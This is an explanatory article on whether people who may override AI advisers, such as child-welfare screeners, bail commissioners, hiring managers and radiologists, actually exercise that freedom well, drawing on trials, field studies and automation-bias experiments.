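# When a decision maker may ignore an AI adviser and rely on human advisers instead

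## What does it mean that a decision maker may ignore an AI adviser?

An AI adviser is a decision support system that gives a score, a prediction or a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. Judges in the United States see risk scores before they rule on pretrial release, doctors see suggested treatments, and bank staff see credit scores. The decision maker, who has the formal authority to decide, may follow the output or disregard it, and can often ask other people too. Legislators and the writers of ethical guidelines rely on that freedom as a safeguard against the system's errors. Whether it works as one depends on how free decision makers are in practice, which varies a good deal between offices.

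In an invented case, a supervisor in a county child-protection office must decide whether to investigate after a teacher phones the hotline about an eight-year-old boy who came to school hungry three days in a row. The supervisor's screen shows an AI risk score of 17 on a scale from 1 to 20. The supervisor's human adviser, the colleague who took the call, recommends against investigating, because the mother lost her job this month and an aunt has begun to bring meals. The supervisor may use the score, the colleague's opinion, both or neither.

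Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has worked in much this way since 2016. Its Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses administrative records to estimate how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed a total of thirteen call screeners and supervisors there for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. A call screener gathers the facts, runs the tool and makes a recommendation. The supervisor then receives both the recommendation and the score, and may reject either.

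### Three roles under one name

If the county's software issued a finished decision that needed only a signature, the supervisor's job would be approval. The decision would take effect unless she refused it, and nobody would expect her to work out her own answer. Approval can become a formality, as in an example from *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority. Bank employees formally decided on each loan and could reject the score supplied by SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. By Barot's account, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2023 that the score was still a fully automated decision because the employees never contested it.

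In some systems, the supervisor reviews the case herself but finds one answer already selected. To choose the other answer, she has to override the default, which means making a final decision that goes against the AI recommendation. Allegheny County sets such defaults at both ends of its scoring scale (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). For a score of 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 in the household, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the form defaults to an investigation. For a score of 1 to 12, when all the children are seven or older, it defaults to no investigation. Supervisors may change either default.

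*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county in which teams of about five people, led by at least one supervisor, could look up a risk score for some families and not for others. The team read the allegation aloud, looked at the score if it wished, and talked until it agreed on what to do. Teams decided each case afresh, with no default and with the score as one input among several. Their notes contain the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

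The same tool can give a supervisor different roles in different cases. Under Allegheny's rules, the boy's score of 17 would appear only as a number for the supervisor to weigh. At 18, the form would open with "investigate" already selected. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) make the same distinction between a screening recommendation and a purely informational score in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

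People nonetheless call all three arrangements "human in the loop". Strictly, the term covers any arrangement in which a decision takes effect only after a person has acted on it, whether that person deliberates for an hour or just signs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the consequential act, and to machine learning, where human responses become training material. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that computer scientists also use it for annotators who label examples for a system still in training. It also finds that readers of European law often mistake a person's presence in the decision chain for the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires. An agency that reports keeping a human in the loop therefore tells the public little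 more than that somebody acts before an investigator visits.

### What the freedom needs in practice

The supervisor has a formal right to leave the score out of account or decide against it, but she needs more than permission to do so effectively. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively only if she can change the outcome (causal power), knows enough about the situation (epistemic access), can choose an action and carry it through (self-control), and wants to do the job properly (fitting intentions). In practice, someone working through a queue of referrals needs time, information, competence, authority and no penalty for disregarding the score. She may lack any of these even though she has the formal right.

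Suppose the supervisor has two minutes for the hungry boy's case and his file is forty pages long. She may set the 17 aside, but she won't have time to find anything to replace it. Two minutes is realistic. In *Sibyl* (2021), researchers watched teams in a Colorado county screen referrals before the county had a model, and the teams decided after one to two minutes of discussion. A shortage of time can also limit use of the tool. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), 16 child-welfare staff, 80 percent of the participants, reported that constraints such as high caseloads kept them from using algorithms as intended.

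A decision maker may lack the information needed to judge a score that comes without reasons. Kawakami and colleagues describe an Allegheny case in which a high score seemed to come mainly from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The call screener knew this, and the office overrode the tool. A supervisor who did not know it would have had the same right to disregard the score but no grounds for doing so. The county tells its workers little about the model, to stop them from adjusting the inputs until they get the score they want.

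Becoming competent at a job takes longer than getting access to its software. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research that caseworkers need about two years to learn the job. A newcomer put in the supervisor's role after eight months of child-protection work could have the case file and time to read it, and still be unable to tell a family that is short of money from one that is neglecting a child. The tool may make this problem worse over time. Of the nine call screeners in the Allegheny interviews, four had never done their current job without it.

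The supervisor lacks authority if a manager must confirm every closure but never opens the queue, so the software sends an investigator even after the supervisor closes the case. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a pseudo-option. Authority can also belong to someone else involved in the decision. In the first years of the Allegheny tool, a call screener who wanted to drop a case with a top score needed a supervisor's approval.

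The penalty is the hardest condition to see from outside. If the supervisor's manager reads out the number of overrides at a monthly meeting, the supervisor may start to save her rejections for the cases she can defend most easily, even though no rule forbids her to reject the 17. Several Allegheny workers described something close to this. They believed that an internal analytics team tracked overrides, though they knew of no fixed limit, and some admitted to siding with the tool against their own judgement. Anyone who overrode the high-risk default also had to write out the reasons, which the designers intended as a prompt to reflect but the workers found tedious.

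These are the perceptions of a small group, and the override figures look less bleak. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff investigated only 66 percent of the cases the tool labelled "mandatory" investigations between August 2016 and the end of 2017. The county's own review reports that supervisors still override the defaults regularly. But the interviews took place when the tool was about five years old, and workers thought they disagreed with it less than they once had. Their freedom to override it could well have shrunk since the first year.

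### Errors in both directions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that it includes. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. Suppose the boy's score is 17 mostly because his separated parents keep reporting each other, and the call notes record this. The supervisor opens an investigation because of the score, without reading the notes. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning. Suppose another referral scores 3 because the family has no history with the county, but the caller mentioned a visiting relative who frightens the child. The supervisor closes the case because the score is low.

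Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when that advice is more accurate. Because a low score preceded a serious injury last spring, the supervisor now dismisses the tool's scores, yet she still trusts a colleague who has misjudged more cases than the tool has. Barot cites experiments on predicting the success of songs in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes turned to human forecasts, whose error rate was up to twice as high.

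Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. The supervisor over-relies if she investigates because of a score inflated by a stranger's records, and under-relies if she dismisses a well-founded 17 and leaves the boy in danger. Both terms describe what happened in a case, whereas automation bias and algorithm aversion describe dispositions that may have caused it. A supervisor who reads every page, finds nothing to contradict a mistaken score and follows it has still over-relied, even though she checked as well as anyone could.

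It is also harder to establish whether a decision about a child at risk was right than whether a quiz answer was. In the Colorado tool, the highest score, 20, corresponded to a 48 percent chance of removal from home within two years, and a score of 15 corresponded to a 14 percent chance. Even if those figures were accurate, more than half of the children with the top score would not be removed in that time. The tool also predicts removal, while the supervisor has to decide whether to investigate. Grimon and Mills report that the county used examples to teach its workers this difference. A child with a long record will probably score high, but the office should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal standard for abuse or neglect. A child with no record and a clear allegation of sexual abuse must get an investigation whatever the score. A supervisor may therefore accept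 that a prediction is sound and still be right to decide against it, so the number of overrides alone cannot show whether people rely on the tool too much or too little.

### The judge and the adviser

Psychologists studied advice between people for decades before AI advisers became common, and their standard experimental model applies easily to AI advisers too. In this model, the judge-advisor system, a participant called the judge makes a first judgement, receives advice, and then makes a final judgement. The adviser has no vote. Suppose the supervisor reads the boy's file alone and puts the chance of serious harm at 20 percent. An adviser puts it at 60 percent, and she settles on 30. She has moved ten points out of a possible forty, or a quarter of the way to the adviser's estimate. Researchers call this fraction her weight on advice.

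*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) summarises what this research found about human advisers. Judges use good advice more than bad, so they have some sense of its quality. They also favour their own opinions and heavily discount advice that is far from what they already thought. This discounting matters for an AI adviser because its advice is most valuable when the decision maker is wrong about the case.

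The model's strength is that it includes a person's first judgement, made before any advice arrives, which offices rarely record. The Allegheny supervisor gets the score with the file, and the colleague whose recommendation she reads has usually seen the score too. Barot warns that a suggestion can anchor people if it arrives before they have made up their minds, and prefers arrangements in which they form their own view first. Laboratory experiments also leave out the caseload and the monthly meeting. Their results are a better guide to how people combine opinions than to whether they dare to reject one.

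For the supervisor and anyone in her position, one question is about bias. Does being free to ignore the score lead her to check it, or does she accept it much as she would if she had no choice? Another question is how much the AI adviser influences her decisions, meaning how they differ from those she would have made without it. An AI adviser may change many decisions even if it has no power to make them.

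The remaining question is accountability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. If the supervisor closes the case and the boy ends up in hospital, she will have to explain why she set aside a score of 17. How much she should be blamed also depends on the practical conditions. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. People seem to view their own responsibility in a similar way. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had one. A supervisor with two minutes and an unexplained number is badly placed to correct the score, which also makes it doubtful that she should be blamed for it.

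## How much does an AI adviser influence decisions it does not make?

To measure an AI adviser's influence, an office would have to compare the decisions its staff made with those they would have made without the adviser. Its files show what the supervisor decided after she saw a score of 17, but nobody knows what she would have decided without it. The office can easily count how often staff override the tool, but that count is a poor guide to the tool's influence.

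### Why the override rate does not measure influence

Suppose two child-protection offices use the same AI tool, and each decides 1,000 referrals a year. In each office, the staff's final decisions match the tool's recommendation in 870 cases and override it in 130, an override rate of 13 percent. An auditor who knew only these figures would conclude that the tool matters equally in both offices.

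The staff of the first office, however, would have agreed with the AI adviser in 800 cases without seeing its output, so the adviser changed 70 decisions. In the second office, the staff would have agreed unaided in only 500 cases, so the adviser changed 370 decisions, more than five times as many.

The figures 70 and 370 are net, so they equal the number of decisions the tool changed only if nobody reacts against its advice. Some people respond to a recommendation to investigate by closing a case they would otherwise have investigated. If 20 decisions in the first office moved away from the tool in this way, 90 must have moved towards it, and the tool changed 110 decisions in all.

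A low override rate can therefore mean that the staff defer to the tool, or that the tool mostly repeats what they already thought. A manager should worry about the staff's independence if they are deferring, but if the tool is mostly repeating their views, she might ask why the county is paying for it.

An AI adviser's influence is no easier to judge in individual cases. Associated Press (2019) reported on a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a court commissioner, Brian Asmus, had to decide whether a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date should pay cash bail. Asmus called it a close call, then said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." A signature bond is a promise to return to court, with no payment, and the Public Safety Assessment is a risk score. A log of overrides would record this hearing as an agreement,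 just as it would if Asmus had decided before he looked at the score. Even his statement doesn't quite establish that the score changed his decision, since in a close call he might have released the man anyway.

### Weight on advice

Researchers can also measure influence by the weight on advice, provided that the decision maker gives a numerical estimate both before and after the advice. As a formula, it is:

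(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the supervisor first estimates a 40 percent chance of serious harm, the AI adviser estimates 80 percent, and she settles on 50 percent, the weight she gave the AI's estimate is (50 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or 0.25. A weight of 1 would mean she adopted the AI's estimate, and a negative weight would mean she moved away from it.

A weight of 0.25 changes what happens to the family only if it moves her estimate across the office's threshold for investigating. Her ten-point increase turns a closed case into an investigation if the office investigates when the estimated chance of harm is 45 percent or more, but it changes nothing if the threshold is 60 percent. An AI adviser that people give little weight can therefore change many decisions in an office where most first estimates are close to the threshold.

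The formula also fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. Advice that confirms an opinion can still influence a decision. A supervisor who sees that the AI's estimate matches her own 40 percent may stop reading the file at page ten and miss the note on page thirty that would have changed her mind.

### Influence before the decision

Both measures start when the supervisor has a case in front of her and a recommendation to accept or reject. By then the software may already have influenced the decision. If it sorts her queue by score, she reads the boy's referral in the morning, while a referral that scored 3 waits until the end of the day and gets only a glance. She has not meaningfully accepted or overridden the recommendation on that second referral, because she has barely looked at it.

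The list of options can have a similar effect. If the form offers only "investigate" and "close", the supervisor may reject the recommendation and still never think of arranging food deliveries for the family. If the screen lists a parent's old drug treatment as the main reason for a high score, she may use her one phone call to the school to ask about drugs and not about the relative who frightens the child.

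An essay in E-International Relations (2022) argues that a military commander can make the final decision and still lose some control over the result, because a decision is the output of a process. Planners in the US Army and Marine Corps set "decision points" in advance, which are moments in an operation when the commander expects to choose between listed courses of action if certain events occur. Those events are hard to track in battle, and parts of the US military want AI systems to help. Such a system would affect when the commander had to decide and what he believed was happening, even if he alone gave the order. The argument is conceptual, and the essay does not measure how much control the commander loses, but it identifies a kind of influence that the override rate and the weight on advice do not capture.

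### Measuring influence by random assignment

The direct way to measure influence is to randomize which cases come with the AI output. Suppose the software shows the supervisor the score for a random half of her next 2,000 referrals and hides it for the rest, but records its recommendation for all of them. Because the assignment is random, the two groups of families will be alike on average. If her decisions match the recommendation in 87 percent of the cases with a visible score and 80 percent of the cases without, the score has raised agreement by seven percentage points, and her office is like the first of the two described above.

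Randomizing by coin toss shows the average difference between the groups, but not which particular decisions the score changed. It also misses any effect the score has before the toss. If the software sorts the queue by score in every case and the coin determines only whether the supervisor sees the number, the sorting has the same effect in both groups, so comparing them can't detect it.

Grimon and Mills used random assignment in their Colorado trial of a child-welfare score. The best-known example in the courts comes from Dane County, where Asmus worked. The Public Safety Assessment there is a points formula from the 2010s, much simpler than a current AI system. It uses nine factors covering the person's age and criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second formula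 combines these with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes that commissioners don't have to follow the recommendation.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a clerk in the trial numbered cases in order as they entered the system. If a case's number ended in an even digit, the court's staff gave the commissioner a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them; otherwise the commissioner got none. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which number would come next. With or without the printout, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers.

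### What the Dane County trial found

The first analysis covered 1,891 people, each at their first hearing in the trial. Commissioners ordered a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without a printout and in 705 of the 948 with one. Imai and colleagues concluded that the score had little overall effect on decisions.

That conclusion depends on what one compares. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares commissioners' decisions with the tool's recommendations, using a slightly updated version of the same data. Without the printout, decisions matched what the tool would have recommended in 659 of 943 cases, or 70 percent. With it, they matched in 716 of 948, or just under 76 percent. The difference of about 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

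The two results are compatible because the recommendations shifted decisions in both directions. According to the published counts, when the tool recommended cash bail, commissioners imposed it 43 percent of the time without the printout and 52 percent with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, they ordered one 85 percent of the time without the printout and 89 percent with it. The extra bail and the extra releases roughly cancelled out, so the overall release rate alone does not reveal the tool's influence.

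The trial also shows that a low override rate can make an adviser look more influential than it is. Commissioners with the printout overrode the recommendation in 24 percent of cases and made the recommended decision in the other 76 percent, but they would have made that decision in about 70 percent of cases without the printout.

Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men whom the tool rated as risky. The data were preliminary, and only about a fifth of the people in them were women.

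The final results, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), cover hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with a two-year follow-up. They again show modest movement towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, commissioners ordered a signature bond in 58 percent of cases without the printout and 45 percent with it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, rising from 19 to 30 percent.

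These changes had no measurable effect on what happened next. Of the people whose commissioner had the printout, 28 percent committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27 percent of the others. The trial also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The first is that the score may not have distinguished risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County. The second is that bail may have deterred hardly anyone, since they estimate that the commissioner's decision would change the behaviour of only about five percent of the people arrested. If the second explanation is right, even a perfect risk score could have done little good there.

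### Did the score make decisions more accurate?

Researchers also want to know whether the AI's influence made decisions better. This is difficult to determine because when a commissioner imposes cash bail, no one can see how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Random assignment can solve part of this problem. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond. Random assignment makes the groups with and without the printout alike, so the figure is 70 in both. If commissioners without the printout release 55 of those 70, they impose needless bail on the other 15. If commissioners with the printout release 52, they impose needless bail on 18. The printout has caused three more needless bail decisions per 100 people. Researchers can calculate that difference without knowing the total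 of 70, because it is 55 minus 52 whatever the total.

With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions when commissioners had the printout. They also estimated that replacing the commissioner with the recommendation would have led to worse decisions, mainly because the tool would have imposed more needless bail. In the version published in *PNAS* in September 2025, they report that a large language model, Llama 3, would also have done worse than the commissioners. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it received only the facts that went into the score.

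Whether the commissioner or the tool decides better depends partly on how bad one thinks needless bail is. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the commissioner clearly preferable if a needless bail decision counts at least 0.35 times as much as a release that ends in a violent offence. For missed court dates, a needless bail decision must count at least 1.63 times as much as a release that ends in a missed date. Below these thresholds, the data favour neither the commissioner nor the tool.

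The trial measures influence imperfectly. The same commissioners decided cases with and without the printout. If they learned which records produce high scores and applied that knowledge in cases without the printout, the comparison understates the tool's influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests partly for this reason, and cite earlier evidence against such carry-over. The prosecution and defence also saw the printout when the commissioner did, so the measured effect includes any influence the score had through these human advisers by changing their arguments.

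### A larger trial in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports data from a trial of the same instrument in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. In this trial, judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. They saw the charges, the police officer's account and any criminal history they looked up, and in a random half of cases they also saw the score. In the table below, "release" means that the judge did not require cash bail, though the person may still have stayed in jail. The percentages come from the counts and shares published for the two trials.

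| Trial | Decisions matching the recommendation, without score | With score | Release without cash bail, without score | With score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 70% | 76% | 75% | 74% |
| Utah | 42% | 48% | 18% | 24% |

Utah judges who saw the score still went against it in about 52 percent of cases, but it influenced them more than that override rate suggests. Agreement with the score rose by about six points, as much as in Dane County, and releases rose from 18.3 to 23.6 percent. With nearly 5,000 cases in each group, a difference of that size is very unlikely to be chance.

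The instrument changed the release rate in Utah but not in Dane County because the judges' own tendencies differed. Utah judges were much harsher than the recommendations, so in nearly all the disagreements the tool recommended release and the judge wanted bail. Following the tool in those cases could only increase releases. Where the tool recommended release, judges granted it in 20 percent of cases without the score and 28 percent with it. An AI adviser's influence therefore depends on what its users would otherwise do, so one county's result cannot be assumed to hold in another.

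Whether Utah's extra releases were an improvement depends partly on values. Imai and colleagues calculate that the more harm one thinks cash bail does in itself, the more often decisions made with the score count as better than decisions made without it. They use the trial to demonstrate a statistical method and do not settle how much harm bail does.

### Scores and recommendations

Both trials tested a package of scores, background information and a recommendation, but the recommendation may have an effect of its own. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others, for reasons outside the researcher's control. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. McKay stresses in *Who decides?* (2025) that the decisions changed even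 when the underlying predictions stayed the same.

If judges used the tool only to learn about risk, a recommendation that contained no new prediction should not have changed their decisions. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets judges share the blame for a mistake, so they have less to lose by making one. This suggests that a screen reading "high-risk protocol" could influence the child-protection supervisor more than the number behind it, even if she knows exactly how the county converts the number into that label.

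### How well do people use their discretion?

An AI adviser's influence does most harm when its advice is wrong, so it matters whether people can tell when it is. A software fault in Allegheny County let De-Arteaga and colleagues study this. For some time after the county introduced its child-welfare tool in 2016, the software miscalculated some inputs, and call screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers could compare the displayed score with the one correct inputs would have produced, and see what the screeners had done.

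Screeners' decisions changed markedly after the tool was introduced, so it influenced them. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They were especially good at spotting scores that were too low. When screeners sent a family for investigation whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but whose true score was higher, county staff opened a case more than half the time.

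The quality of investigations also seems to have improved. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that before the tool was introduced, staff accepted 18 percent of investigated families for services and connected another 19 percent to a case that was already open. Afterwards, those shares were 21 and 23 percent, and the share of investigations that led to neither fell from 63 to 56 percent. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so other changes in the county could explain some of the improvement. Acceptance for services is also a judgement by county staff, so it doesn't prove that a child was in danger. Many of the errors in the scores were mild, so the result is weaker evidence of how screeners would respond to a badly wrong score.

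Judges in a large bail study did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) asked whether judges who override an algorithm add useful information or bring back human mistakes. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, describes the data as pretrial decisions in a US city from October 2016 onwards. As in Dane County, the researchers could not see how detained people would have behaved had they been released. But cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others, so the researchers used the lenient judges' cases to learn how defendants behave when a stricter judge would have detained them.

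*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that 90 percent of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An average over all judges would hide that group, and a ban on overrides would prevent the good ones as well as the bad.

Hiring managers in private companies resembled most of those judges. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. According to an earlier version of the paper (Li, Hoffman and Kahn), the firms' 131 locations received the test at different times, so locations without it could be compared with those that already had it. Managers could still hire someone with a weak result over someone with a strong one.

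If managers overruled the test because they had noticed something it missed, their exceptions should have turned out to be good workers. Because a manager with few strong candidates has to make more exceptions, Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who faced similar pools of applicants. The managers who appeared to make more exceptions had worse hires on average. The first version of the study dates from 2015, so the test is older than current AI hiring tools, but managers still face much the same choice between a score and their own impression.

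### Why the results differ

The call screeners did better partly because they had relevant information the tool lacked. They had spoken to the person who reported the child, and they could look up the family's history themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, summarizing the research, notes that the county's data systems still showed screeners the correct history when the tool had miscalculated it. A screener who saw a low score beside a long record of past referrals had a reason to doubt the score.

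Judges and managers have private information too. A judge may hear how long a defendant has lived in town, and a manager sees how an applicant behaves in an interview. But these details help only if they predict the outcome, and a confident manner in an interview may be a poor guide to how someone will work. The studies also tested different tasks. The Allegheny study tested whether people notice when a tool has malfunctioned, while the bail and hiring studies tested whether people can improve on a tool that is working normally. Improving on a working tool is probably much harder, and noticing a malfunction is no evidence that people can do it.

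The way errors are measured also helps explain why Dane County's commissioners look better than the tool while most of the judges in the bail study look worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted needless cash bail as an error. By their account, the bail study focused on misconduct among the people judges released. A judge who spares many harmless people from bail gets credit under the first measure but may get little under the second. The places and algorithms also differed, so the two findings don't contradict each other, and neither supports a general claim that judges are better or worse than risk scores.

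Another likely cause is feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a review of experiments, cites research in which people who learn the correct answer after each case become better at judging their own accuracy and the AI's. Bail judges get such feedback for only some of their decisions. If a judge detains someone against the algorithm's advice, he will never learn whether that person would have come back to court. The hiring manager never sees the work of the applicant she turned down. The supervisor who overrides a low score and investigates can learn within weeks what the investigator saw, if somebody tells her. If she overrides a high score and closes the case, hearing nothing more could mean that the child is safe or only that nobody has called again.

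Incentives also affect when people use their discretion. A manager may prefer an applicant he would enjoy working with, even if the firm would prefer the one with the better test result. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election, and that their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the algorithm's greater influence during the campaign did little for public safety.

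## Does the freedom to ignore AI advice prevent automation bias?

The argument that this freedom prevents automation bias is based on responsibility. Because the supervisor may reject the hungry boy's score of 17, she is responsible for the decision and has a reason to find out whether the score is sound. She therefore checks it and follows it only if it is right. On this view, automation bias mostly affects people who have no real choice.

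The freedom to ignore AI advice prevents automation bias only if the decision maker notices that the case needs checking, can tell good advice from bad, has the time, and is willing to make the effort. Researchers have tested these conditions since the 1990s, mostly on people who could reject the advice, and those people still accepted a good deal of bad advice. These experiments are good evidence that automation bias persists when people can reject advice. They are weaker evidence of how much worse people would do without that freedom, because few included a comparison group that had to follow the advice.

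### Noticing that something is wrong

Much of this research goes back to flight simulations that the psychologist Linda Skitka ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map could not. Everything was on the same screen, so the students could check the aid at a glance.

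The aid gave no prompt for six of the simulation's 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). The aid also made six recommendations that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65 percent).

The freedom to reject advice helped here, since students who had to obey would have followed all six wrong recommendations. The aid was also useful overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. On average, students with the aid guessed that 82 percent of its recommendations were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they followed its bad advice.

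Pilots did no better in a related trial, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Researchers reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides a cockpit message, then put them on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco during which the display falsely reported a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

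People can miss a contradiction in several ways. The supervisor may not read the call notes. She may read that the boy's separated parents keep reporting each other but assume that the model already accounts for it, or she may read that line without taking it in. Requiring her to open the notes before deciding would solve only the first problem.

A missing warning may be harder to question than a false one, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines how radiologists used an AI system for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in ordinary clinical work. They accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Yet follow-up scans were more likely to support the radiologists when they overrode a negative result and diagnosed a clot than when they dismissed a positive one. Their disagreement with the system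 fell sharply at first and then levelled off, possibly because they had learned when to trust it or because they had begun to check less carefully.

### Telling good advice from bad

A supervisor who checks an AI's work still has to recognise its errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as the work of an AI system, but had planted the errors by hand. Participants caught 82 percent of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77 percent of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of those that broke a rule about which emissions count, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. They spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether or not they judged it correctly, so haste probably does not explain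 the difference.

Most possible errors in a child-welfare score are hard for a supervisor to detect. The supervisor will probably spot a wrong date of birth, but it is much harder to see that a model has treated a family's poverty as a sign of neglect.

Expertise reduces automation bias but does not prevent it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 and 46 percent correctly. Even their accuracy fell by nearly half when the suggestion was wrong, although they were free to judge the images for themselves.

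People may also get worse at judging cases unaided as they use an AI adviser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, cites a study in which clinicians became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after they started using it. This is one study, and nobody yet knows whether such a decline lasts. If it does, the freedom to ignore the AI adviser becomes less useful the longer people work with one.

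Radiologists also make mistakes when they combine a sound AI prediction with their own observations. In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, but information about the patient's circumstances did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although both came partly from the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues report the same result in a version dated August 2026.

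The supervisor could easily make the second mistake. Suppose that one in ten children referred to her office is in serious danger, so the odds are 1 to 9. The boy's file shows five earlier referrals, and a record like that is four times as common among children in danger as among the rest. That raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a 31 percent chance. The AI score is high too, but only because it is based on the same five referrals. If the supervisor treats the score as fresh evidence and multiplies by four again, she gets odds of 16 to 9, or 64 percent, which is about twice what the evidence supports.

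If the model had instead drawn on hospital records she cannot see, she should revise her judgment substantially in response to the score. Agarwal and colleagues' result suggests she would revise it too little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another experiment, where participants kept giving weight to their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

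### Cadets who rejected bad advice

People can do better than this, at least on a simple task. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age, who had also attended university. Participants had ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

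The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could confirm the right answer by looking. Kahn and colleagues estimate that members of the public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 18 percent of the rounds where they received one, and cadets in 8 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. They changed their answers almost equally often whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person.

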